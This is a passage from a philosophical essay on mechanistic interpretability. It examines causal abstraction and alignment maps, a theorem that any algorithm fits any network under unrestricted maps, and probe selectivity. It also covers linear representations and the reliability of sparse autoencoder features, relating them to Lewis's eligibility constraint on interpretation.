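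A language model is a network trained to continue text, and engineers turn one into an agent by letting it issue commands and read the results repeatedly until it finishes a task. The commands are better candidates for intentional actions than a classifier's captions, and the task gives an interpreter some evidence about the agent's goals. It is harder to say whether the agent perceives anything. If it receives only text, the function of one of its states may be to respond to the word "dog" rather than to dogs. Williams's order of explanation puts language last, which suits such a system badly. Pautz's idea that one can believe something by accepting a sentence suits it better, but he adds that understanding the sentence requires conscious experience, and it is disputed whether any language model has that. Williams requires functions instead of conscious experience, and design and training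 might supply them.

It is also disputed whether an agent responds to reasons when it changes its answer in light of new evidence, or only continues text as a reasonable writer would. Suzy and the careful utilitarian blame the same people for the same acts, but Williams interprets them differently because one infers her verdicts from a theory and the other jumps to them. An agent's answers could likewise fit either kind of process, and an interpreter applying Williams's theory would have to find out which one produced them.

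## Does looking inside a network remove the indeterminacy?

Whether an agent responds to evidence or only imitates a reasonable writer depends on the steps between its input and its output. Researchers can examine these steps in a neural network because they can record and change any activation. They might hope this rules out strange interpretations that fit the network's behaviour. The most developed method relies on causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm. How much this method rules out depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into the algorithm's variables.

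### A circuit that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the method with a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and then two faces, and says whether both pairs show the same relation. If the faces are a smile and a frown, the answer is "no" after two identical diamonds, because only the first pair match, and "yes" after two different shapes, because neither pair match.

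A simple circuit solves the task if we code each picture as 0 or 1. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, two variables in the middle and one output:

- B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 ("yes") if B1 and B2 are equal, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

An intervention sets a variable to some value, regardless of the inputs, and lets the rest of the circuit run as usual. In an interchange intervention, the value comes from a run on different inputs. On the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so the answer is "no". On the inputs 0, 0, 1, 1, B2 is 1. If we copy that value into the first run, the answer changes to "yes", although the inputs are the same.

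Geiger and colleagues compare the circuit with a small neural network they designed by hand. It has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. In the first layer, the first unit gives the amount by which input 1 exceeds input 2, or 0 if it doesn't, and the second gives the amount by which input 2 exceeds input 1, so both are 0 when the inputs match. The third and fourth units compare inputs 3 and 4 in the same way. An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no".

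They match B1 with the first two units and B2 with the other two. On the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, the third unit is at 1 and the fourth at 0, and the output is positive. On 0, 0, 1, 1, both units are at 0. Copying these two zeros into the first run brings the output down to 0, so the network switches from "no" to "yes", just as the circuit did. For the circuit to be an abstraction of the network, the same must hold for every intervention *i* that the researcher allows:

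translation of (the network's state after *i*) = the circuit's state after the intervention that corresponds to *i*

A probe could show that the third and fourth units carry information about whether the second pair match. The swap is stronger evidence because it shows that the network uses this information the way the circuit uses B2.

### Alignment maps

The hand-built network keeps B1 and B2 in separate units, but networks that learn from examples usually spread a piece of information over many units and use each unit for several purposes. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the pairs task and could not find separate sets of units for B1 and B2. When they rotated the space of activations, replacing a layer's activations with the same number of weighted sums of them, some of the sums matched B1 and others matched B2.

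A rotation is one example of an alignment map, the function that translates a network's activations into variables that can be matched with those of an algorithm. An interchange intervention through an alignment map has four steps:

1. Run the network on one input and use the map to translate a layer's activations into a new list of numbers.
2. Do the same for a second input.
3. Take the numbers matched with one of the algorithm's variables and copy them from the second list into the first.
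4. Translate the mixed list back into activations and let the network finish its run.

The fourth step requires a map that works in both directions, and the analyst must also decide which maps to allow. The strictest choice leaves the activations as they are, so each variable must have its own units. A looser choice allows linear maps such as rotations, so a variable can have its own directions. The loosest allows any reversible function. According to Geiger and colleagues, a network implements an algorithm only relative to such a class of maps.

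A second circuit from their paper shows how much the choice matters. Its variable D1 records whether the first pair match, while D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Nothing in this circuit depends on D1, and no variable records whether the second pair match. But we can define a variable that does, B2, as 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. For example, if the first pair match and the answer is "no", the second pair must differ, and B2 is correctly 0. This translation is reversible and turns the second circuit into the first.

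However, imitating an intervention on the first circuit requires an elaborate change to the second. To imitate holding B1 at 1, we have to fix D1 at 1 and also rewire D2 so that it responds only to the second pair. If we allow operations like this, the second circuit implements the first algorithm, even though it never compares the results for the two pairs.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If an analyst allows every reversible map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

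1. We could number all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This holds for texts and for digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead the network to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
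5. The network solves the task, so on ordinary runs it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Only countably many activation patterns can arise from ordinary runs or from earlier swaps between them, but a real number can take uncountably many values. The map can therefore translate each pattern into a list of real numbers, each of which is enough to identify the whole pattern. We then assign one entry to each variable that the algorithm computes at that layer, and a lookup table can convert the entry into the value the variable should have. A spare entry records the earlier variables for use in later layers.

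An interchange intervention mixes entries from two runs, which gives a list that no ordinary run produces. We have not yet defined which activations the map translates such a list back into, so we can choose them. We work out what the algorithm would answer after the same swap, and map the mixed list to unused activations from which the network gives that answer. Such activations are always available, because slightly changing a pattern of activations doesn't alter the network's answer. Each answer therefore has uncountably many patterns, and we have used only countably many.

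The network now gives the algorithm's answer after every swap, because the map contains all those answers. The construction requires only that the network keep inputs apart and be able to produce every answer, so it works however the network solves the task. A permuted interpretation similarly scrambles what the names refer to and then builds the correction into the predicates. Here the map scrambles the activations, and its inverse corrects for this.

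The theorem's conditions are idealised but not far-fetched. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, meet the second condition with probability 1 before training if their activations are exact real numbers. Computers round activations, so the proof does not strictly apply to real machines. The third condition can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though apparently it rarely does. More seriously, the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new ones.

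### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn the maps, training each one on a large set of interchange interventions so that the network's answers after a swap agreed with the algorithm's. They then measured how often the two agreed on interventions not used in training. They compared the identity map (which leaves the activations unchanged), linear maps, and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks, which they could make more powerful by adding layers or units.

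Sutter and colleagues ran one experiment on the pairs task, with each picture replaced by a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and answered more than 99 per cent of questions correctly. They tested three algorithms. The first computes whether each pair matches and compares the results, as in the circuit above. The second computes this only for the first pair and does the rest in one step. The third copies the first item and then works out the answer. With linear maps, agreement for the first two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the network holds these variables mainly in its earlier layers. With non-linear maps, agreement was close to perfect in every layer, and the apparent evidence about location disappeared.

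For the algorithm that copies the first item, agreement stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map, about what guessing would achieve. The network may still use that algorithm. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 interventions, it fitted more than 99 per cent of them, but on the usual 1,280,000 it could not get above 55 per cent. They concluded that an alignment exists but was probably too complicated for the map they used.

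Sutter and colleagues also tested cases where they knew which algorithm was correct. In another task, the right answer is "yes" if the first and second of three pairs both match, or if the second and third both match. One algorithm checks these two combinations, then whether either holds. Another checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third does, then whether both checks succeed. The two always give the same answer. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm internally and another to use the second. In the first network's second layer, linear maps gave perfect agreement with the first algorithm and about 75 per cent with the second. For the other network, they gave perfect agreement with the second algorithm and about 65 per cent with the first. With non-linear maps, these differences almost vanished, so the analysis no longer showed which algorithm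 the researchers had built in.

Sutter and colleagues then turned to language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and uses it to choose the name. They aligned this algorithm with the middle layer of four models from the Pythia suite, which researchers can study at many stages of training. The four models had between 31 million and 410 million weights.

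Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four models, and the alignment was perfect before training, when the weights were random. After training, it was somewhat worse for the two smallest models, which still could not do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A network that fails on ordinary sentences can still give the right answer after a swap, because the map can translate the mixed list into activations that happen to make the network print the right name. A map with enough layers can learn the task itself and use the network only to print the result.

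The results from different stages of training are more encouraging. The largest model began to learn the task around the 3,000th training step. A non-linear map with eight layers achieved nearly perfect alignment at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Training therefore seems to change the network so that simpler maps suffice, and a measure that allowed only simple maps would detect the change. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to conclude that the model encodes the variable linearly, but say they cannot justify the inference formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

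### Several explanations for one network

The theorem concerns alignment maps of unlimited power, but restricting the maps does not always leave a single explanation. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and others had already shown in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map between a given network and a given algorithm is not unique either. It therefore defines a network's representations using linear maps that can magnify their inputs only by a limited amount, so that a faint trace in the activations does not count.

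We may learn little about a network's parts even if the network exactly matches an algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the two can agree under every corresponding intervention even when we don't know where the network represents the algorithm's variables. To locate them, we also need each of the algorithm's variables to correspond to its own block of the network's variables. Researchers who want to label one direction in a network need this stronger result.

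Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a linear map can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More powerful maps make this more likely. In one experiment, the researchers found an apparent pathway by which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying powerful maps when simple methods fail, since a variable that a simple map misses may be present in a non-linear form. It recommends doing so on tasks hard enough to expose false matches.

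### When does an algorithm explain a network?

Sutter's theorem resembles older arguments in philosophy. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if a physical system computes whatever we can map its states onto, the claim that something computes is trivial. Suppose an algorithm passes through state S, then state T, then state S again, while a rock in the sun warms from 10 to 11 to 12 degrees. If we map 10 and 12 degrees to S and 11 degrees to T, the rock has run the algorithm by this standard. The obvious objection is that the mapping covers only what actually happened, not what the rock would have done if the algorithm had started in state T.

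Chalmers answered in 1996 with stricter conditions on the mapping. The algorithm's states must have several components, the physical system must have a part for each one, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. These conditions exclude the rock. But as Geiger and colleagues point out, Sutter's theorem is a stronger triviality argument, because an alignment preserves the result of every interchange intervention on each of the algorithm's variables. So requiring the right causal relations is not enough, at least if the analyst may divide the network into parts in any way.

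Geiger and colleagues consider two ways of excluding the strange alignments. We could allow only maps onto parts of the network that are natural in a metaphysical sense, or we could start from a separate theory of what the network's states represent and accept only algorithms that agree with it. They observe that neither restriction follows from their own view of causal explanation, which holds that explaining something means knowing what would change it. The alignments in Sutter's theorem fully meet that standard, because we can use them to work out exactly how to manipulate the network to produce any result the algorithm predicts, and to change one variable without disturbing the others.

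They therefore accept the theorem. They find it useful to have a minimal notion of implementation, on which a network implements every algorithm that solves its task and fits inside it. They compare the theorem with results that people usually welcome, which show that any agent that behaves in a certain way must contain a certain internal structure. On this reading, the proof gives a method for controlling the network, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

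Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation is mostly one that helps us predict what the system will do in new circumstances. If we cared only about a fixed list of inputs and one network at one moment, they think it would be hard to ask for more than the theorem provides. In practice, we see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest. We may also want to predict how further training will change it, and the tasks we care about, such as summarising a text, have no complete list of cases.

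Suppose a child succeeds with pairs of shapes and faces, and we think she has learned the circuit described earlier. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to succeed with arrows, because she only has to treat them as new values of A3 and A4. If she fails, B2 at best represents sameness within some limited range of pictures. Geiger and colleagues cite a similar study of language models by Huang and others. Using only linear maps, they found that locating a model's causal variables helped predict its answers to unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the unfamiliar version might give the price in a different currency.

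Geiger and colleagues conclude that an algorithm supports predictions of this kind only if the network encodes it in a way that suits how the network works. They also give a reason to expect simple algorithms to do well: people and neural networks both tend to generalise in ways that favour short descriptions of their data, and some networks seem to replace memorised answers with general methods during training. If so, the algorithms that researchers find simplest may resemble the ones that successful networks learn. But they do not propose one class of maps for every case, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one task to another.

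Experiments by Sutter and colleagues give this reply some support. They trained the maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with entirely different names. Even complex maps could not align the algorithm with the untrained language model, but for the trained model non-linear maps still worked perfectly and linear maps worked fairly well. The test therefore distinguished a model that had learned something from one that had not, without restricting the maps in advance. Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter's team could not learn the required maps even with reversible networks. This matches the results only for the algorithm that copies the first item in the pairs task, because the team did learn the maps for the other algorithms.

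Success on new examples is not always enough. In the pairs task, the most powerful maps agreed with the algorithm more than 80 per cent of the time on an untrained network, even though they were tested on interventions they had not met in training. In the language task, it mattered that the test sentences contained a new *kind* of input, and an analyst has to decide in advance which differences make a kind new. Predicting answers also cannot separate the two algorithms for three pairs, because they agree on every possible input. Only the network's responses to interference, errors or further training could distinguish them. Geiger and colleagues include further training among the things that we want to predict, but Sutter's results give no evidence about it.

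### Why error needs a simpler description

Any rule that prefers the best-fitting algorithm faces a further difficulty when the network makes mistakes. Geiger and colleagues require that a representation carry information, be used, and be capable of misrepresenting. Causal abstraction handles the first two requirements well, since it tests what a variable correlates with and what happens when someone changes it, but the third is harder to meet.

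Suppose a network performs the pairs task with ten shapes, so that there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible inputs. It makes one systematic mistake. Whenever the second pair is a square followed by a diamond, it goes into the state it normally enters when the shapes in the second pair match, and it gives the wrong final answer. This happens on 100 inputs, because the first pair can take 100 forms. It seems natural to say that the network gives the wrong answer because it represents the square and the diamond as the same shape.

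The circuit described earlier, extended to ten shapes, agrees with the network on 9,900 of 10,000 inputs. If we replace B2 with a variable that is 1 if the second pair match *or consist of a square and then a diamond*, the new circuit agrees with the network on all 10,000 inputs and after every interchange intervention. But if the new circuit is the correct description, the network has made no mistake about the shapes, because its inner state correctly records that the pair belong to the disjunctive category. We can write every other mistake into the algorithm in the same way, so an algorithm that copies all the mistakes will always fit at least as well as one that does not.

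Looking inside the network does not remove the problem that the dusk foxes example posed for charity, because the disjunctive variable matches the network's inner workings exactly as well as it matches the network's answers. A network can therefore misrepresent something only if a simpler but less accurate description is sometimes better than a more accurate one.

Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the less accurate description. First, the network may belong to a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, in which case the simple circuit describes what the network is moving towards. This reason applies during training but is weaker for a classifier whose weights no longer change, unless its engineers retrain it when they notice mistakes. Second, attributing simpler algorithms may generally lead to better predictions. That is plausible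 for an isolated slip, but if the network always labels squares and diamonds as the same shape, a description that includes the mistake predicts its answers better. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary, as it did with "fruns", because a coined word for the disjunctive category would make the two circuits equally short.

### Two kinds of trade-off

Choosing an alignment map resembles choosing an interpretation on Lewis's account, which balances fit with usage against eligibility. An analyst can nearly always increase a map's agreement with an algorithm by making the map more complicated, just as an interpreter can increase fit by assigning more gerrymandered contents. If only accuracy matters, every algorithm can be made to fit the network. But an analyst who cares only about simplicity will leave the activations unchanged and miss variables that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues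 see no principled way to balance accuracy against simplicity, and Lewis was also vague about how much weight fit and eligibility should each get. Researchers who used probes had already argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

However, the reasons for preferring simplicity differ. A complicated alignment map is suspect because it may perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, as the maps for untrained language models did. Interpreting the dog state as *dog, or fox seen at dusk* adds no computation. Lewis objects to this gerrymandered content because the property marks no real similarity between things. A simple map is therefore good evidence that the network contains some variable, whereas for Lewis the naturalness of a content is part of what makes an interpretation correct.

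The two trade-offs also concern different things, since an alignment map describes an encoding and an interpretation assigns a content. Suppose one unit in a classifier is active for all dogs and all foxes seen at dusk, and for nothing else. The encoding is simple, but the unit could represent dogs, with some mistakes, or the disjunctive category, without any. Another classifier might respond only to dogs but spread this information over its units so that only a non-linear map with several layers could recover it. Its content would be natural despite the complicated encoding. A rule that favours linear maps might find the unit in the first classifier and miss the variable in the second, but it would not determine what either classifier represents.

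Geiger and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. To give B2 the content that two faces have the same expression, they assume that A3 and A4 already represent the expressions and work inwards from there. The algorithm itself operates only on zeros and ones. If A3 and A4 instead recorded whether a face was smiling *or was frowning at dusk*, B2 would record whether the faces were alike in that respect, and every swap would give the same result as before. Causal abstraction can therefore show that one state depends on others in the right way, but something else must determine what the inputs and outputs represent.

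## What makes an encoding natural for a network?

Sutter and colleagues proved that an analyst who accepts every reversible alignment map can match a network with almost any algorithm for its task. In practice, researchers accept only some encodings, such as those in single units, directions, sparse combinations of directions, or any form with a short description. Each restriction works like an eligibility constraint, except that it ranks encodings rather than contents. It helps settle what a network's states are about only if what the network encodes simply is linked to what it represents.

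### Single units

Under the strictest restriction, only single units, often called neurons, count as natural encodings. Units have some special status because each one applies a nonlinear function to its own total input. Rotating the activations before that step would change what the network computes, so the units are not an arbitrary choice of axes.

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz 2023) reviews ways of finding out what a unit responds to. Bau and colleagues used one of them, network dissection, to compare the part of an image where a unit is most active with the objects that a separate program had marked in the image. They found a unit for aeroplanes in a network trained only to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. Räz objects that the program can choose only from a fixed list of objects, so the best match on the list may still be wrong.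 Asking people to inspect the images removes this limit but brings back Quine's problem about rabbits, because where we see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

Many units also respond to unrelated things. Räz mentions one that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and a popular explanation is that networks have more features than units, so they store features as overlapping directions. But someone who insisted on single units could reply that this unit represents the property of being a cat or a car. That encoding is very simple, and the unit may fit the property perfectly. Researchers reject this reading because the property is gerrymandered, and so they look for cats and cars elsewhere in the activations. They are using a judgement about which contents are natural to decide which encodings count, but we would need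 the reverse if encodings were to settle contents.

### Probes and random labels

Probes can look for information anywhere in a layer, but a powerful probe finds too much. If the activations preserve everything about the input, a large enough probe with enough training examples can learn any task from them, including tasks the network never performs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. They trained probes to label words with 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label, so "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

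| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score equally well on parts of speech, but the 1,000-unit probe does nearly as well on random labels, so its success on parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Words that share a random label form a category with no pattern, like Lewis's miscellaneous classes. Selectivity therefore measures how much more easily a probe finds a natural category than a gerrymandered one.

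Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to encode the grammar. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps with both the grammatical task and the control task.

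Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the correct labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a probe that predicts the labels, followed by whatever Bob needs to correct its predictions:

total length = bits for the probe + the sum of −log₂ *p*(correct label) over all the words

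Alice needs 1 bit to send a word's label if the probe gives the correct label a probability of one half, and about 0.015 bits if it gives 0.99. A large probe that has memorised the labels makes the second part of the message short but the first part long. In another version of the measure, Alice sends the labels in batches, and she and the receiver both retrain a probe after each batch. She then needs fewer bits if the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples than if it needs thousands.

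On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 91.9 per cent on random labels. The total description lengths differed far more, at about 85,000 bits for parts of speech and 470,000 bits for random labels. Voita and Titov found that this result barely depended on the size of the probe, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to choose the size by hand.

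Control tasks are still in use, though not everyone accepts the reasoning behind them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that probes a language model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a high score on random labels must come from the probe itself. That assumption might fail because activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, nevertheless presents selectivity as the standard check.

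Researchers now also design control tasks to test whether probes rely on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a model's internal state from one point in its written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for the Llama model and 0.263 for the Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

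None of these corrections separates *dog* from *dog, or fox seen at dusk*. If no photograph shows a fox at dusk, both contents give every photograph the same label, so their selectivity and total description length are the same. If some photographs do show one, and the dog state comes on for them, the gerrymandered labels will take fewer bits to send. Description length penalizes an elaborate rule for reading the activations, but a simple rule reads the gerrymandered category from this network.

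### Linear directions

Many researchers accept only encodings that a linear probe can read. Besides being simple, a linear probe performs the same calculation as a unit in the next layer, which adds up weighted activations. If the dog state is a direction, any unit in the next layer can read it in one step. If only a probe with several layers could recover the information, the network would need several layers to use it. The network can therefore use a linear encoding immediately, though it may not do so.

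The linear representation hypothesis makes this into a claim about how networks store everything. In the version that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, set out, the activations *f*(*x*) for an input *x* are a weighted sum of fixed directions:

*f*(*x*) = *z*₁(*x*)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*x*)*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ(*x*)*a*ₘ

Each direction *a* represents one feature, and the corresponding *z* is the strength of that feature in the input. A headline about a Wimbledon final might have positive values for tennis, England and the players' names, and zero for nearly everything else.

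Some encodings do not lie along a single direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Engels and colleagues that activations for the names of weekdays in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, form a cycle. On a circle, Sunday can be next to Monday, which is impossible if the days lie in order along a single direction. A linear probe for each day could still work, because a straight line can separate any one corner of a seven-sided figure from the other six. Seven accurate probes would therefore label the days well without showing a researcher that the model arranges them in a cycle.

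Csordás and colleagues reported a sharper counterexample in 2024, in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They trained the networks to repeat lists. The smallest ones stored the items at different scales rather than in different directions, an arrangement nicknamed an onion. This is roughly like storing the digits 4 and 7 as the single number 47. Multiplying such numbers by a fixed weight doesn't recover the second digit, but subtracting the 40 first leaves the 7. Larger networks did learn linear encodings, so the restriction to linear encodings may suit most big models but be wrong as a general rule.

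Linearity also allows too many candidate features. A 500-dimensional space contains infinitely many directions, including one halfway between *dog* and *teapot*, and a linear probe can read them all equally easily. Something other than linearity has to determine which directions are features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, from another network's activations. It relies on the idea that any one input involves only a few of the things a network can represent. It works as follows:

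1. An encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *z*, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. In the simplest design, it computes a weighted sum for each feature and replaces negative results with 0.
2. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction *d* by its number in *z* and adds up the results, together with a constant. The total is *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*.
3. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constants to make this quantity as small as possible, on average: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …).

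The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most of the numbers in *z* to zero. A widely used variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest numbers. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

This objective resembles the score *L* + *wM* for interpretations. Dividing the objective by λ gives a measure of simplicity plus an error multiplied by 1/λ, so 1/λ corresponds to *w*. Researchers set λ by hand, and no theory determines the right value.

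Lewis's constraint measures simplicity in a fixed vocabulary, but the autoencoder learns its vocabulary during training. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine can have a single entry for *blue square*. Suppose that the directions for *blue* and *square* are at right angles, have length 1 and are both active at strength 1. Using both gives a penalty of 2λ. A single direction of length 1 halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty is therefore lower for the composite, just as the coined word "fruns" made the permuted theory shorter.

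### Do sparse autoencoders find the same units each time?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would recover a network's own list of features. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that do not break down into others. They compared eight autoencoders with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2.

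To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. The 1,536-feature dictionary, for example, had a feature for the phrase "make sure" with no counterpart in the 768-feature one. To test whether features break down into simpler ones, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of the larger dictionaries. It described each direction with about four simpler ones on average. A feature for Albert Einstein became a mixture that included science, famous people, German, and words beginning with "E". These mixtures accounted for 55.47 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown is real but incomplete. The researchers conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and advise others to use the size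 that suits their task.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness more directly. They trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in another, and counted the pair as shared if the encoder and decoder both matched closely. In autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features were shared. With 32,000 features on a much smaller model, the figure was 42 per cent, and across nine runs about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one run. Some of the unmatched features had convincing labels, such as abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. An interpretable feature may therefore be one of several that the same method could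 have found.

Later results are more mixed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with 16,384 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were rarer, mattered less to the model's predictions and often responded to fragments of spelling. Together, though, they occupied much the same region of the activation space in each run. Two runs might describe the same plane using different pairs of axes. The restriction to sparse dictionaries would then determine the plane but give us no reason to prefer one pair of axes to the other.

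A stable dictionary would not be enough either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two autoencoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while using different features for the same input. For example, four features in a plane could have directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The point (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, and it is also the sum of the other two. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so the training objective of a TopK autoencoder that allows two active features doesn't favor either. Nelson and colleagues give conditions that nearly exclude such cases, and modify the autoencoder's design to meet them more closely. They regard agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, because a method that gives different features on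 different runs cannot be reliably finding the network's true features.

Agreement between autoencoders can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned that a public collection of autoencoders had all started from the same seed, which probably explains why another team had found their features easy to match. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes another design's stability to shared starting weights. Even agreement between independent runs shows only that the method, the network and the data together determine the answer. For example, every run may find *blue square* if the penalty favours it.

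In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which features were recovered. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and it recovered almost all of them when every feature was equally common. Recovery also depends on how few features are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that autoencoders can recover the true features completely in the extreme case where almost no input has more than one active feature.

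Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, with one component frozen at its random starting values or kept close to them. These autoencoders scored about as well as ordinary ones on how easy their features were to label (0.87 against 0.90) and how well they supported precise edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the labeled feature.

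Peng and colleagues make the best case for unique features. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true, with *M* features of which at most *K* are active at once. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than *K* active features, and that a dictionary with fewer than *M* entries must sometimes use at least 2*K*. They compare this to inventing a word for a tree beside a pavement. The word is convenient for someone who sees one every morning, but to describe a tree in a field, that person needs a second invented word that removes the pavement.

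One condition is that features combine in sufficiently varied ways, which removes the advantage of *blue square*. If *blue* can be strong while *square* is weak, and vice versa, a single direction halfway between them cannot describe every mixture. Another condition rules out dictionaries like the one with four directions in a plane.

Peng and colleagues also derive the prediction that small dictionaries should contain the most common features, and that larger dictionaries should keep these and add more. This can be tested without knowing the true features. They tested it on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, and found that about 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 had matches at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. This is good evidence that features don't always split into finer ones as dictionaries grow. But the matched features amount to only about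 2 per cent of the largest dictionary, and the test doesn't show how reliable the rest of it is. The result agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that runs overlap less as dictionaries grow, and with the artificial tests, in which the most common features were the easiest to recover.

If the theory is right, it supplies a vocabulary in which no coined word gives an unfair advantage, as physics did for Lewis. But the vocabulary consists of directions, and the theorem would hold whatever those directions represented.

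### Information, use and error

Before asking what a direction is about, we need to know whether it represents anything. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for this in 2023, which are information, use and possible error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on them.

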